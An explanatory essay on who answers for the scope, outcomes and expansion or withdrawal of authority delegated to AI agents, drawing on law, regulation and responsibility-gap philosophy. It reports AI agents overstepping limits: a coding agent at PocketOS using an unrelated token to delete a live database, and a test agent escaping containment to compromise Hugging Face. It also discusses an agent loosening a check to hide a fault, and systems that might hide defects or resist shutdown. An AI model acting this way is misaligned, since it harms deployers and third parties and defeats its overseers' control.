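# Accountability for delegated AI authority: who answers for its scope, its outcomes and its expansion or withdrawal

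## What it means to delegate authority to an AI system

Delegation means giving someone else a task and the power to carry it out, as when a company lets its buyers commit money up to a limit or a landlord lets an agent sign leases. Organisations and individuals now also delegate to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan several steps towards a goal and carry them out through tools such as a payment system, a database or a command line. Such an agent can pay an invoice, change a customer's record or run code without a person approving each step.

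Delegated authority is permission, from someone entitled to give it, for an AI system to take certain actions on their behalf. Its scope is the set of actions, objects, amounts and dates that the permission covers. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (Bucci and Lu), an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a digital identity standards body, traces authority to a role, a contract, a statute or a legally recognised relationship such as that of parent and child. It holds that no automated system generates authority of its own. It follows that nobody can give an agent more authority than they have. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives organisations a similar rule of thumb, that a person should not be able to set permissions for an agent that exceed their own.

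A system that only gives advice exercises no authority. If it recommends a refund and a clerk pays it, the clerk has acted. Bucci and Lu hold that a system exercises authority when it commits resources or changes the state of something, though they concede that much software falls between advising and acting, because it filters and ranks cases in ways that shape the outcome without formally deciding it.

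### Capability, access and authority

Capability is what a system can do, which depends on whether the model can work out the right command and issue it. Access is what the system's credentials let it do. A credential is a password, key or token that another computer accepts as proof of permission. Authority is what the system has permission to do. In a well-run office the three roughly match, and people rarely need separate words for them.

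Bucci and Lu build their report on the gap between what they call functionality and authority. They argue that a system can perform a task accurately and still exceed its permission, and that it can stay within its permission and still do damage because someone set the scope badly. Better accuracy fixes neither problem. An agent with a £50 refund limit that correctly works out that the shop owes a customer £300, and pays it, has exceeded its authority. If the permission reads "refunds up to £50" and nothing else, an agent that pays £45 on a five-year-old order has kept to its terms, even if the refund harms the shop.

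Access sits between the two because computers cannot check authority directly. They check a token, which encodes only part of what the person granting permission intended. It may include "can issue refunds" but omit "for returned goods". An employee with a master key generally understands that she is not entitled to open every door. Software needs that limit built in, and Bucci and Lu observe that without it, the system acts to the full extent of what it can do.

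In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Financial Express covered the account published by its founder, Jer Crane, in *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for trials, when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for another token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains at Railway, its data host. The agent used it to send Railway a command to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so the command deleted both in nine seconds, with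 no request for confirmation.

The agent was evidently able to compose the command. It also had access, because the token, according to Crane in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, carried "blanket authority" (meaning access) over Railway's whole interface, including deletion. But the agent had no authority to delete anything, because nobody had asked for a deletion and the token was meant for managing domains. Crane says that he did not know how much the token could do and that Railway gave no warning when he created it. If so, he had handed over far more access than he realised, and the permission he had in mind was not recorded anywhere a computer could check it.

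The account is Crane's own, and the "confession" that made the story famous is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model produced it when he asked for an explanation. The confession is still useful because it identifies the written rule that the agent said it had broken, which concerned destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code. Deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover the deletion. The nature of the task put the deletion out of bounds, and a human engineer would have understood that without a rule.

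Official vocabulary does not always distinguish what an agent can do from what it is permitted to do. IMDA uses "action-space" for the range of actions an agent may take, gives "authority" and "capabilities" as synonyms, and defines it by which tools the agent can use. By that definition, the PocketOS deletion comes close to counting as permitted. Yet the same framework lists "unauthorised actions" among its risks, meaning actions outside the agent's permitted scope, such as proceeding without the human approval that company policy requires. That category makes sense only if an agent can have the tools for an action but lack permission for it. The framework's practical advice to give an agent only the tools and data its task needs is still sound, since this brings the agent's access closer to its authority. How far the delegator can narrow that access depends partly on suppliers. If a supplier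 offers only a broad key, the delegator must pass it on or do without.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's scope and powers from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself when and how to act. An agent can have wide autonomy within a narrow scope, or have broad powers but follow a fixed procedure at every step.

### The parties, and an invented refund agent

A hypothetical shop receives 400 refund requests a day, and a clerk spends two minutes on each. This takes 13 hours and 20 minutes a day, nearly two full-time posts. The shop considers letting an AI agent pay refunds of up to £50 on its own. This would save staff time, but if every request fell within the limit and the agent wrongly paid the full £50 on each, the shop would lose £20,000 in a day.

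| Party | Part in the arrangement | In the invented shop | In the PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegator | Grants the authority | The shop, through its head of customer service | PocketOS |
| Deployer | Puts the system to work and gives it access | The shop | PocketOS |
| Developer | Trains the model or builds the agent product | An AI company, and the software firm that sells the refund agent | Anthropic (the model) and Cursor (the product) |
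| User | Interacts with the system or works with its output | Customers who write to it; clerks who take over its cases | Whoever set the staging task |
| Affected third party | Feels the effects without having granted the authority or run the system | Someone who bought a gift, when the refund goes to the wrong card | Car rental firms, and drivers with bookings |

The delegator and the deployer are usually the same organisation, but they can be different parties. When a traveller tells a booking site's agent to spend her money, she is the delegator and the site is the deployer. Using an agent does not in itself give someone the power to grant it authority. A customer who demands £200 from a shop's refund agent is making a request, which does not change the scope the shop set.

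Third parties can bear most of the harm. *Gone in 9 seconds*, published in Information Age, quoted Crane as saying that three months of reservations and new sign-ups had vanished, which left car rental companies without records of their customers. Those companies had no say in what the agent could access. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

Railway, the hosting company, fits none of the five rows. IMDA's framework has a separate category for tooling providers, the firms whose services agents connect to. The PocketOS case shows why that category may be useful, since the token without limits and the backups on the same volume were features of Railway's product. The framework also divides the work inside the deploying organisation. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may see, product teams build, test and monitor them, and security teams set the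 baseline protections. In the invented shop, the head of customer service would grant the permission and someone in IT would issue the credentials. Even if both did their jobs competently, the access IT enabled could differ from what the head of customer service intended.

### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" has at least four meanings in discussions of AI agents. A person or system can be responsible for a task, as when a shop puts its agent in charge of small refunds. "Responsible" can also mean accountable, which is having a duty to explain a decision to others and bear the consequences of their judgement. It can mean blameworthy, or deserving reproach, which ordinarily depends on what someone knew and could have done. Finally, it can mean liable, which is having a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty, even if one doesn't deserve reproach.

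Suppose that the invented shop allows sixty days for returns, while its agent works from an old page that gives customers thirty. The agent tells forty people that they are too late. The agent had the task. The head of customer service has to account for the error, to the customers and to her own directors. Who deserves blame is harder to settle: perhaps the employee who loaded the old page, perhaps the manager who skipped a test, perhaps nobody, if the shop checked with reasonable care and the software failed in a way that no one could have foreseen. (Philosophers call a harm for which no person can fairly be blamed a responsibility gap, and they disagree about whether such gaps exist.)

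Businesses can be held liable for an AI agent's actions before that argument is settled. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied it, because consumers are entitled to fair treatment whether a person or an AI serves them. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The regulator's examples of problems to fix quickly include an agent that overlooks an extended returns policy.

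So people can and do delegate tasks to machines, but the other three questions remain open and may have different answers. An agent can generate an explanation on request, as the one at PocketOS did. But accountability also involves bearing consequences, and current agents have no assets to pay from and no job to lose.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also includes the "transfer of authority, responsibility, accountability". Either party may be a human or an AI. Transferring accountability makes sense between people, since a contractor who takes on a job also takes on the penalties for failing at it, although the client may still have to answer to others for hiring him. It is unclear what it would mean for an AI agent to receive accountability. Tomašev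 and colleagues warn that unless someone works out for AI the link between authority and responsibility that human delegation has, responsibility will become so diffuse that nobody can locate the moral or legal fault. Their proposed remedies include strict roles, bounded scopes and auditable records. It is safer to say that the delegator transfers the task and grants the authority, and to argue separately about who bears accountability, blame and liability.

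### The decisions that someone must answer for

Human decisions led to the deletion at PocketOS, although nobody approved the deletion itself. One person stored a powerful token in a file, and others designed the token without limits and put the backups beside the original. When an agent acts without approval, people make their decisions before or after the act, and six of those decisions need an owner.

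The invented shop first decides whether to let software pay refunds at all. Setting the scope of that authority is a separate decision, and it requires more precision with software than with a person. Bucci and Lu contrast human delegates, who can ask about an unclear instruction or decline to act, with automated systems, which act as far as their rules permit. An ambiguity that a clerk would quickly settle can therefore lead to a payment. The shop's plan already has an ambiguity, because it covers paying refunds but the shop has not decided whether its agent may refuse them, which the agent would be doing if it told a customer she was too late.

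Someone must then supervise the agent's use of its authority and repair the harm when things go wrong. Both tasks depend on records. A log showing that the agent paid £38 to a certain card is of limited help. Bucci and Lu want the record to include the basis on which the system treated the action as permitted. Without it, the shop could see that money had left but not tell whether the agent had breached its scope or the scope had been wrong from the start. The shop needs better controls if the agent breached its scope and a better rule if the scope was wrong, and in either case it must remedy the harm to customers.

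Expansion can be a decision to widen the scope or loosen its conditions, for instance by raising the limit to £100. It can also happen without anyone deciding, as when IT connects the agent to a new system, or when the agent passes part of its work to another agent (sub-delegation) and each agent in the chain receives slightly more power than it needs. Bucci and Lu ask for explicit review of any expansion. They would also treat a choice to relax checks or monitoring as a decision about risk that needs a recorded approval from a named person, even where engineers regard it as tuning.

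Withdrawal means suspending, narrowing or ending the authority. To take effect, the change has to reach the computer that checks each payment. A system that checks permission only when a session opens may go on paying after the shop withdraws authority. Even with a check at every payment, a refund can be in progress when the withdrawal happens, and Bucci and Lu regard that race as unavoidable. Somebody at the shop has to decide beforehand whether such a payment goes through.

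Besides judging whether the agent is good at refunds, the shop's managers therefore have to settle who remains responsible, and in which of the four senses, if it pays the wrong person or turns away the right one. A clerk judges each request as it comes, but with the agent the shop would be approving in advance every refund of a stated kind that meets stated conditions, which is called preauthorisation. The managers need to work out how to do this while keeping the conditions that made the clerk's payments acceptable, and which cases the agent should pass to a person, which is called escalation. They also need to settle who should decide if a manager proposes a limit of £100 after the agent has a good three months, or if a clerk wants it switched off after a bad week.

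## The view that whoever grants the authority stays responsible

The simplest answer to the managers' question is that the shop remains responsible for its refunds, whoever or whatever pays them. On this view, a delegator can hand over a task but not the duty to answer for it. Regulators tend to agree. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which announces IMDA's framework, emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable. The Competition and Markets Authority's comparison between an AI agent and an employee leads to a similar conclusion. The argument for this view has four steps, some of which are moral and some of which depend on what present systems are like.

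### The argument, step by step

The argument begins with the purpose of accountability. A customer who has lost money to a mistake wants an explanation and compensation. Future customers want the prospect of penalties to make the people in charge careful, and they want those people to change the arrangement if it fails anyway. A party can therefore be accountable only if it can give reasons, respond to sanctions, pay compensation and change how the work is done.

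Present AI agents lack some or all of these abilities. They come closest to being able to give reasons, but IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so the shop would need its own records to check the agent's explanation. An agent cannot compensate anyone because it owns nothing. It could rewrite its own permissions if given access, but a delegator who allowed that would have lost control of the scope of the agent's authority.

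*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) compares an AI agent with a scientist running a physics simulation. The scientist could make a failing run look successful by loosening an accuracy check, but she knows that discovery might damage her career and takes that into account before deciding. If an agent does the same thing, engineers may retrain the model, narrow its permissions or shut it down. DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, counts these responses as engineering feedback rather than sanctions, because none gives the agent a future of its own to protect while it is choosing what to do. The consequences fall on the people and institutions around the agent, a mismatch DeBardeleben calls accountability asymmetry.

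The asymmetry remains even if an agent can predict consequences. The agent may correctly predict that a looser check will hide a fault in the simulation, and loosen the check anyway because its deployment rewards finished runs. The asymmetry also remains if the model is aligned, meaning trained to behave as people intend. DeBardeleben accepts that an aligned model may behave very well, and that many AI systems will outperform many people, but argues that the model would still have nothing at stake.

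The paper makes a good case that current agents cannot bear consequences, but it is conceptual and includes no experiment comparing people with agents, so it does not establish that agents behave worse as a result. DeBardeleben also concedes that consequences often put little pressure on people. An employee who plans to resign next month, for example, may hardly feel it. DeBardeleben allows that future systems might care about staying in operation or keeping a good reputation, in which case penalties could influence them. But a system deliberately given such concerns might hide its defects or resist shutdown.

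So far the argument shows only that the agent is not accountable, and it could still be that nobody is. The third step is that the delegator is accountable because it chose the scope, supplied the access and takes the benefit. It would be unfair for the invented shop to keep the saving in staff time while its customers bore the consequences of the errors. This step is weaker where the delegator had little real choice or information, as in the PocketOS founder's account of the token.

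Finally, if delegation removed responsibility, anyone could shed a duty by automating it. Schneier (2026), a security technologist, notes in *AI and Liability* that a company is liable for mistakes by the writers it employs. If it could escape that liability by replacing them with AI, it would have a reason to do so even if the AI wrote worse. Schneier concludes that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

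This last step is very strong for duties the delegator already had. The shop owed its customers refunds before it bought any software, and buying software does not cancel that duty. The step is weaker for harms that the old arrangement never produced. No clerk would have broken into a courier's computers to look for a missing parcel, so how much the shop must do to stop an agent from trying needs a separate argument.

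| Step | Kind of claim | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability needs a party that can give reasons, respond to sanctions, pay and change the arrangement | Moral | A good account of accountability that needs none of these |
| Present AI agents lack some or all of these abilities | Factual, except that the inability to own assets is legal | Different systems, or a law that let them hold assets |
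| The delegator chose the scope and benefits from the work | Factual about the choice and the benefit; moral about what follows from them | A supplier that left the delegator little choice or information |
| Otherwise anyone could shed a duty by automating it | Moral, with a prediction about incentives | Another party that takes over the whole duty |

None of the four steps is a rule of law. Whether a court would order the shop to pay depends on legal doctrines, most of which are decades older than AI agents.

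### Agents, contractors and tools in law

In law, a principal is someone who authorises another person, the agent, to act for her. If a company's buyer signs a contract within the authority the company gave him, the contract binds the company. It usually does so even if he broke a private instruction, provided the company had led the seller to believe he had authority. Employers must also pay for many wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers were not careless. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and one traditional reason for it is that employees can seldom afford to pay for the harm they do.

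An organisation is not normally liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but it keeps some duties even when it contracts out the work. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a ten-year-old pupil who had suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. A contractor had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard, and the council argued that it was not liable for their negligence. The court held that, if they had been negligent, the council had breached its own duty to the child, because it remained responsible for ensuring that care was taken of her during the lesson even though it had delegated the lesson itself.

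Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, limited such non-delegable duties to cases with five features. The claimant is especially vulnerable or dependent. An existing relationship places her in the defendant's care. She has no control over how the defendant carries out its obligations. The defendant has delegated a function that is part of the duty it took on, along with the control over her that this function involves. The delegate has been negligent in performing that function. Most of these features would be present if a hospital let an AI system adjust a patient's medication, but not if a shop let one pay refunds to adults.

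The last feature is hard to apply to software. Essex was potentially liable because people at the pool might have been careless, and a program cannot be careless in the ordinary legal sense. A court would have to either compare what the program did with what a careful person would have done or look for a careless person behind it, and *Woodland* does not settle which.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law from the American Law Institute, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent, because a legal agent must be a person who can hold rights and owe duties. The official commentary applies the same rule when a program malfunctions in a way its user did not anticipate. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, points out that this works against companies, because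 an employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee had abandoned his job to pursue something of his own, but cannot make that argument about a tool.

But the owner of a tool is not liable for all the harm it causes. If a van's brakes fail despite proper maintenance, the driver may owe nothing in negligence. Classing a program as an instrument determines whose conduct a court examines, but the victim can still lose. Schneier's comparison with human staff could therefore produce a different result from the *Restatement*. Suppose the invented shop tests its agent carefully, and the agent then makes an error that would count as negligence in a clerk. The shop is liable regardless of its own care if the court treats the agent like a clerk, but may have a defence if the court treats it like a van.

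Contract law is more settled. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person's review. Such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what they were doing or read the terms, so a US shop could not escape a refund agreement merely because no employee had seen it. The Act leaves other defences, such as mistake, to general contract law. Its own rule on errors protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and gets no chance to correct it, but does not protect the business that runs the agent from the agent's errors.

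### Moffatt, the Google ruling and AB 316

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a refund much like those the invented shop handles. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother died. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could claim the airline's lower bereavement fare afterwards, which Air Canada did not allow. *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, a note by the law firm DWW, records that the chatbot also linked him to a page that contradicted it.

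Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for what the website told people. Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, identified this as one of two key passages. The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's summary of the airline's argument, which the tribunal complained Air Canada had not explained, although later accounts, including Schneier's, attribute the claim to the airline.

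The decision is narrower than its most famous passage suggests. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, negligence in making it, reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, essentially the difference between the two fares, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*. The tribunal did not decide what would happen if an airline had taken reasonable care and its chatbot still gave a wrong answer.

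The tribunal also did not decide whether a company can protect itself through its contract terms. Air Canada relied on its tariff but did not supply the relevant sections, so the defence failed for lack of evidence, as Foster and Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* explains. A small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind the courts. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools, and it can support little more than that.

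A German court has since held a company responsible for AI output without requiring that it had been careless. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making certain claims about two publishing companies in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting summary began with "yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had confused the publishers with other firms. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the source listed first did not mention the publishers.

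The court treated the summary as Google's own statement. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and the court reasoned that only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, but the court answered that people remain liable for a false statement even if their readers could have disproved it with further research. Freedom of expression gave Google little protection, because an algorithm had produced the opinions in the summary and they expressed nobody's conviction.

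The judges also worried that victims would have no remedy. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to correct a falsehood that took some investigation to disprove. This worry is close to the fourth step of the moral argument, since a duty that every speaker has would lapse once software did the speaking.

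The ruling is only an interim injunction, backed by fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court applied a rule that whoever causes an interference must stop it, even if they are not at fault. The publishers did not seek damages, which under German law generally require intent or negligence. The court also left open the possibility that a duty to check a summary begins only when someone complains, because the publishers had complained and Google had not checked. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that Google plans to appeal, and that in June a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion in a different context. The Berlin court regarded AI Overviews as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited liability.

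Google was both developer and deployer, so the Munich court did not have to choose between the two. If they were separate firms, some of the court's reasons would apply to the deployer and others to the developer. Like Google, a shop that buys a refund agent introduces it and offers it to customers, but only the supplier can influence the model's algorithms.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The statute creates no new ground for suing, so a claimant still has to prove negligence or some other legal wrong. Because it covers both developers and users, courts have to work out how they should share the cost.

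Firms can divide some of the responsibility between themselves by contract. Dickinson Wright quotes the updated terms of one large AI provider, under which the business customer is "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. Such a clause can stop a shop that uses the AI from recovering its losses from the provider. It does not bind the shop's customers, who never agreed to it and can still claim against the shop.

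### Giving the duty to particular people

A judgment against the shop does not specify who on its staff should have done what. IMDA revised its framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, and still treats deploying organisations and the people who oversee agents as accountable for what the agents do. The framework is guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

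In one of its case studies, PwC Singapore built a system of three agents to draft parts of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the use is appropriate and remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight. A risk team advises on controls. The team that built the system maintains its safeguards and manages changes to the model, and the staff who use the drafts must review and approve them before anyone relies on them. Having one owner for the whole and separate owners for the parts is sensible, but this is an easy case because a person checks every draft before it has any effect. The invented shop's agent would pay refunds without that check, so its owner would answer for payments that nobody had seen.

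IMDA also recommends that each agent have a unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Tying it to another agent is useful only if that agent is itself tied to a person or department, because otherwise someone tracing a bad refund would find only a second program. IMDA advises deployers to set out each side's obligations in supplier contracts and to ask suppliers for narrowly scoped keys and logs of the agent's actions. If a supplier cannot provide these, IMDA suggests considering alternatives or narrowing the use. The delegator's duty can therefore include declining to delegate some of the work.

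The EU AI Act turns similar advice into law, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Its definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

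Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. A deployer would struggle to oversee a system that lacked this design.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally scheduled most of them for August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the invented shop would have none of these duties even then.

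Assigning the duty in advance addresses a weakness that DeBardeleben sees in relying on liability alone. DeBardeleben agrees that firms should be liable, just as we hold people and organisations responsible for autopilots and medical devices. But the threat of a lawsuit can affect an agent's behaviour only through the people who set its permissions. Unless they respond by adding limits and checks, liability applies only after the harm and does nothing to stop the payment. DeBardeleben mainly proposes that the process that proposes an action should never be the only one that approves and audits it. For the shop, this might mean using a separate program to reject a second refund on the same order and making a named manager responsible for whether it works.

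### Harm that the delegator could not foresee

Critics object that a delegator cannot fairly answer for what it could not foresee. People delegate to agents partly because agents work out their own steps, so the delegator does not know those steps in advance. The head of customer service might approve a clear and limited task and later learn that the agent had done something no one in the business had imagined.

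The usual reply is that the delegator answers for granting the authority and for the safeguards around it, and could foresee enough to get both right. Suppose that, after a software update, the invented shop's agent starts reading a shoe size of 45 as a request for £45. Nobody could have predicted that mistake, but the managers could have predicted that the agent would sometimes pay refunds it should not. A daily refund limit of £2,000 would have capped the day's loss at that amount, whatever the cause. Without a limit, the shop could lose £18,000 in a day if the agent paid £45 on all 400 requests.

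British negligence law makes a similar distinction. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy suffered severe burns when one fell in and caused an explosion. The House of Lords held that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, even though the explosion was not. By that reasoning, the shop could not defend itself by arguing that the agent's mistake was strange.

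This reply also applies to the most serious agent incident of 2026. In July, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, an AI agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and DeBardeleben notes that no human directed them individually. OpenAI did not know about the vulnerability, but people there chose to tell the agent to pursue advanced exploitation, to reduce its tendency to refuse such work, and to rely on containment that failed. Those people can be asked to defend their choices.

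This reply can be taken too far. After any accident, one can think of a safeguard that would have prevented it, even if the only one is not using an agent. If delegators must answer for every harm because they could have declined to delegate, it no longer matters whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the rule becomes strict liability, which means liability without fault. That may be a good rule in some areas, but it has drawbacks. Schneier cites tests in which Google's AI Overviews had mistakes about 10% of the time, and calculates that this would mean 16,000 faulty summaries a second across more than five trillion searches a year. (The calculation assumes that every search produces a summary.) He thinks the Munich ruling could be devastating for the product if it stands, and that pressure on Google to make harmful errors exceedingly rare would be good. A small firm with a useful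 but imperfect agent might instead stop offering it.

Strict liability is easiest to defend when it concerns only who pays. Suppose the invented shop has set a narrow scope, tested the agent, capped its payments and watched its logs. A hidden fault in the supplier's update then makes the agent send thirty refunds to the wrong cards before the monitoring stops it. The shop still owes the thirty customers their money, and the head of customer service has to explain the failure and put it right. But it would be unfair to blame her, since she did what a careful manager would do. Under the view that the delegator stays responsible, the customers therefore get compensation and an explanation, but they have no one to blame.

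Criminal law generally requires more than a loss that someone should compensate. Dickinson Wright notes that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its state equivalents generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agent was breaking into computers. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, could expose the builders and business users of agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking. Civil liability fits the argument that delegation does not transfer responsibility. Criminally punishing a business that had taken proper care would need further justification, because a conviction normally expresses blame.

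Some victims may not even be compensated. If the shop's agent overloaded a small courier's website while checking on parcels, the courier would have no contract with the shop and would generally have to prove that the shop had been careless. AB 316 would stop a Californian shop from arguing that the agent had acted autonomously, but the shop could still argue that it had taken reasonable care and could not have foreseen the harm. If that argument succeeded, the courier would bear the loss unless it had a claim against the developer.

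## The view that some harm leaves nobody fairly to blame

Nobody deserved blame for the thirty refunds that the shop's agent sent to the wrong cards. Some philosophers expect such cases to become more common as organisations hand more work to machines that learn, and consider this a serious moral problem. The problem takes its name from Matthias's paper *The responsibility gap* (2004).

### Matthias's argument

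Matthias begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and whoever runs it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Responsibility follows control in both cases, and Matthias thinks that learning machines break this pattern. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

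1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. Some machines that learn behave in ways that nobody involved can predict or control well enough.
3. For some of the harm these machines cause, therefore, there is nobody whom it would be fair to blame.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer wrote a sound learning program, but the system has since changed its own settings in response to the people using the building. The system learns by trial and error, so the manufacturer cannot remove the errors without stopping the learning.

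Having a person supervise the machine often defeats its purpose. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. If an expert could check every result, nobody would need the program. The invented shop has a milder version of this problem, since a clerk who checked every refund would use up the time the agent saves.

Matthias concludes that society must either do without such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

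The argument is weakest on probability. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that engineers may know how often a system goes wrong, but he denies that this helps to assign responsibility, because a statistic cannot rule out a particular error. Yet people are regularly blamed for taking risks whose outcome they could not predict. A drunk driver does not know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone. A manager who let the agent pay refunds without a daily limit can likewise be blamed for taking that risk, even if he could not predict which refunds would be wrong.

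The remaining harm occurs despite reasonable precautions, and Matthias accepts that such harm is not new. If a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, when radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, nobody blames the technician, and society shares the cost through taxes or insurance. He claims that learning machines make these cases more common, which is plausible, but he offers examples rather than a count. He also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, obscuring the possibility that a court will order compensation without finding anyone at fault.

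The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. He imagined an aircraft that chooses its own targets and bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people, and a system that chooses for itself will sometimes act in ways they did not predict. Blaming the commanding officer, who sent the aircraft out but did not pick the target, becomes less fair the more the machine decides, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine itself.

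Sparrow adds a premise that Matthias does not use, that a war is fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He therefore concludes that armies should not use such weapons. This premise is far more plausible for killing than for refunds. Someone who thinks blame is still fair can also reply that an officer who uses a weapon knowing it is unpredictable had control over that decision.

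### Four gaps and a proposed remedy

That reply comes from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021). In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that learning machines did not create it. In large bureaucracies and companies, so many people contribute to a decision that it can be impossible to find one who is at fault, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. AI involves more people in the decision and makes the process harder to understand.

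| Gap | What is missing | Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example | In the invented shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone it is fair to blame for a wrong | An avoidable car crash that no individual could predict or prevent | A hidden fault in an update sends refunds to the wrong cards |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | A doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis to a patient | A clerk cannot tell a customer why the agent turned her down |
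| Public accountability | Public officials' ability to explain their actions to citizens | A government that relies on a private firm's AI for its decisions | None, though a tax office with a refund agent could have one |
| Active responsibility | People who see that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to act on it | Managers who look only at the technical benefits | IT staff who regard wrong refunds as customer service's problem |

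A remedy for one gap may do nothing about another. If the agent reliably explained each refusal, the clerk could answer the customer, but an explanation given afterwards does not show that anyone could have foreseen the mistake. Compulsory insurance would compensate victims even if nobody explained the mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that paying compensation is a weak incentive for a company that can easily afford it.

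They propose designing for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Its two conditions apply to the software and to the people and rules around it. One of them, tracking, requires this whole arrangement to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the people whose reasons ought to count. The invented shop fails this condition if it extends its returns period to sixty days for its customers' benefit and the agent keeps applying thirty.

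Tracing requires that, for each significant action, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do. The same person must also recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does, and be able to fulfil that responsibility. Suppose only the supplier's engineers know that the agent confuses shoe sizes with prices, and only the head of customer service feels answerable to customers. Tracing fails because nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of duty.

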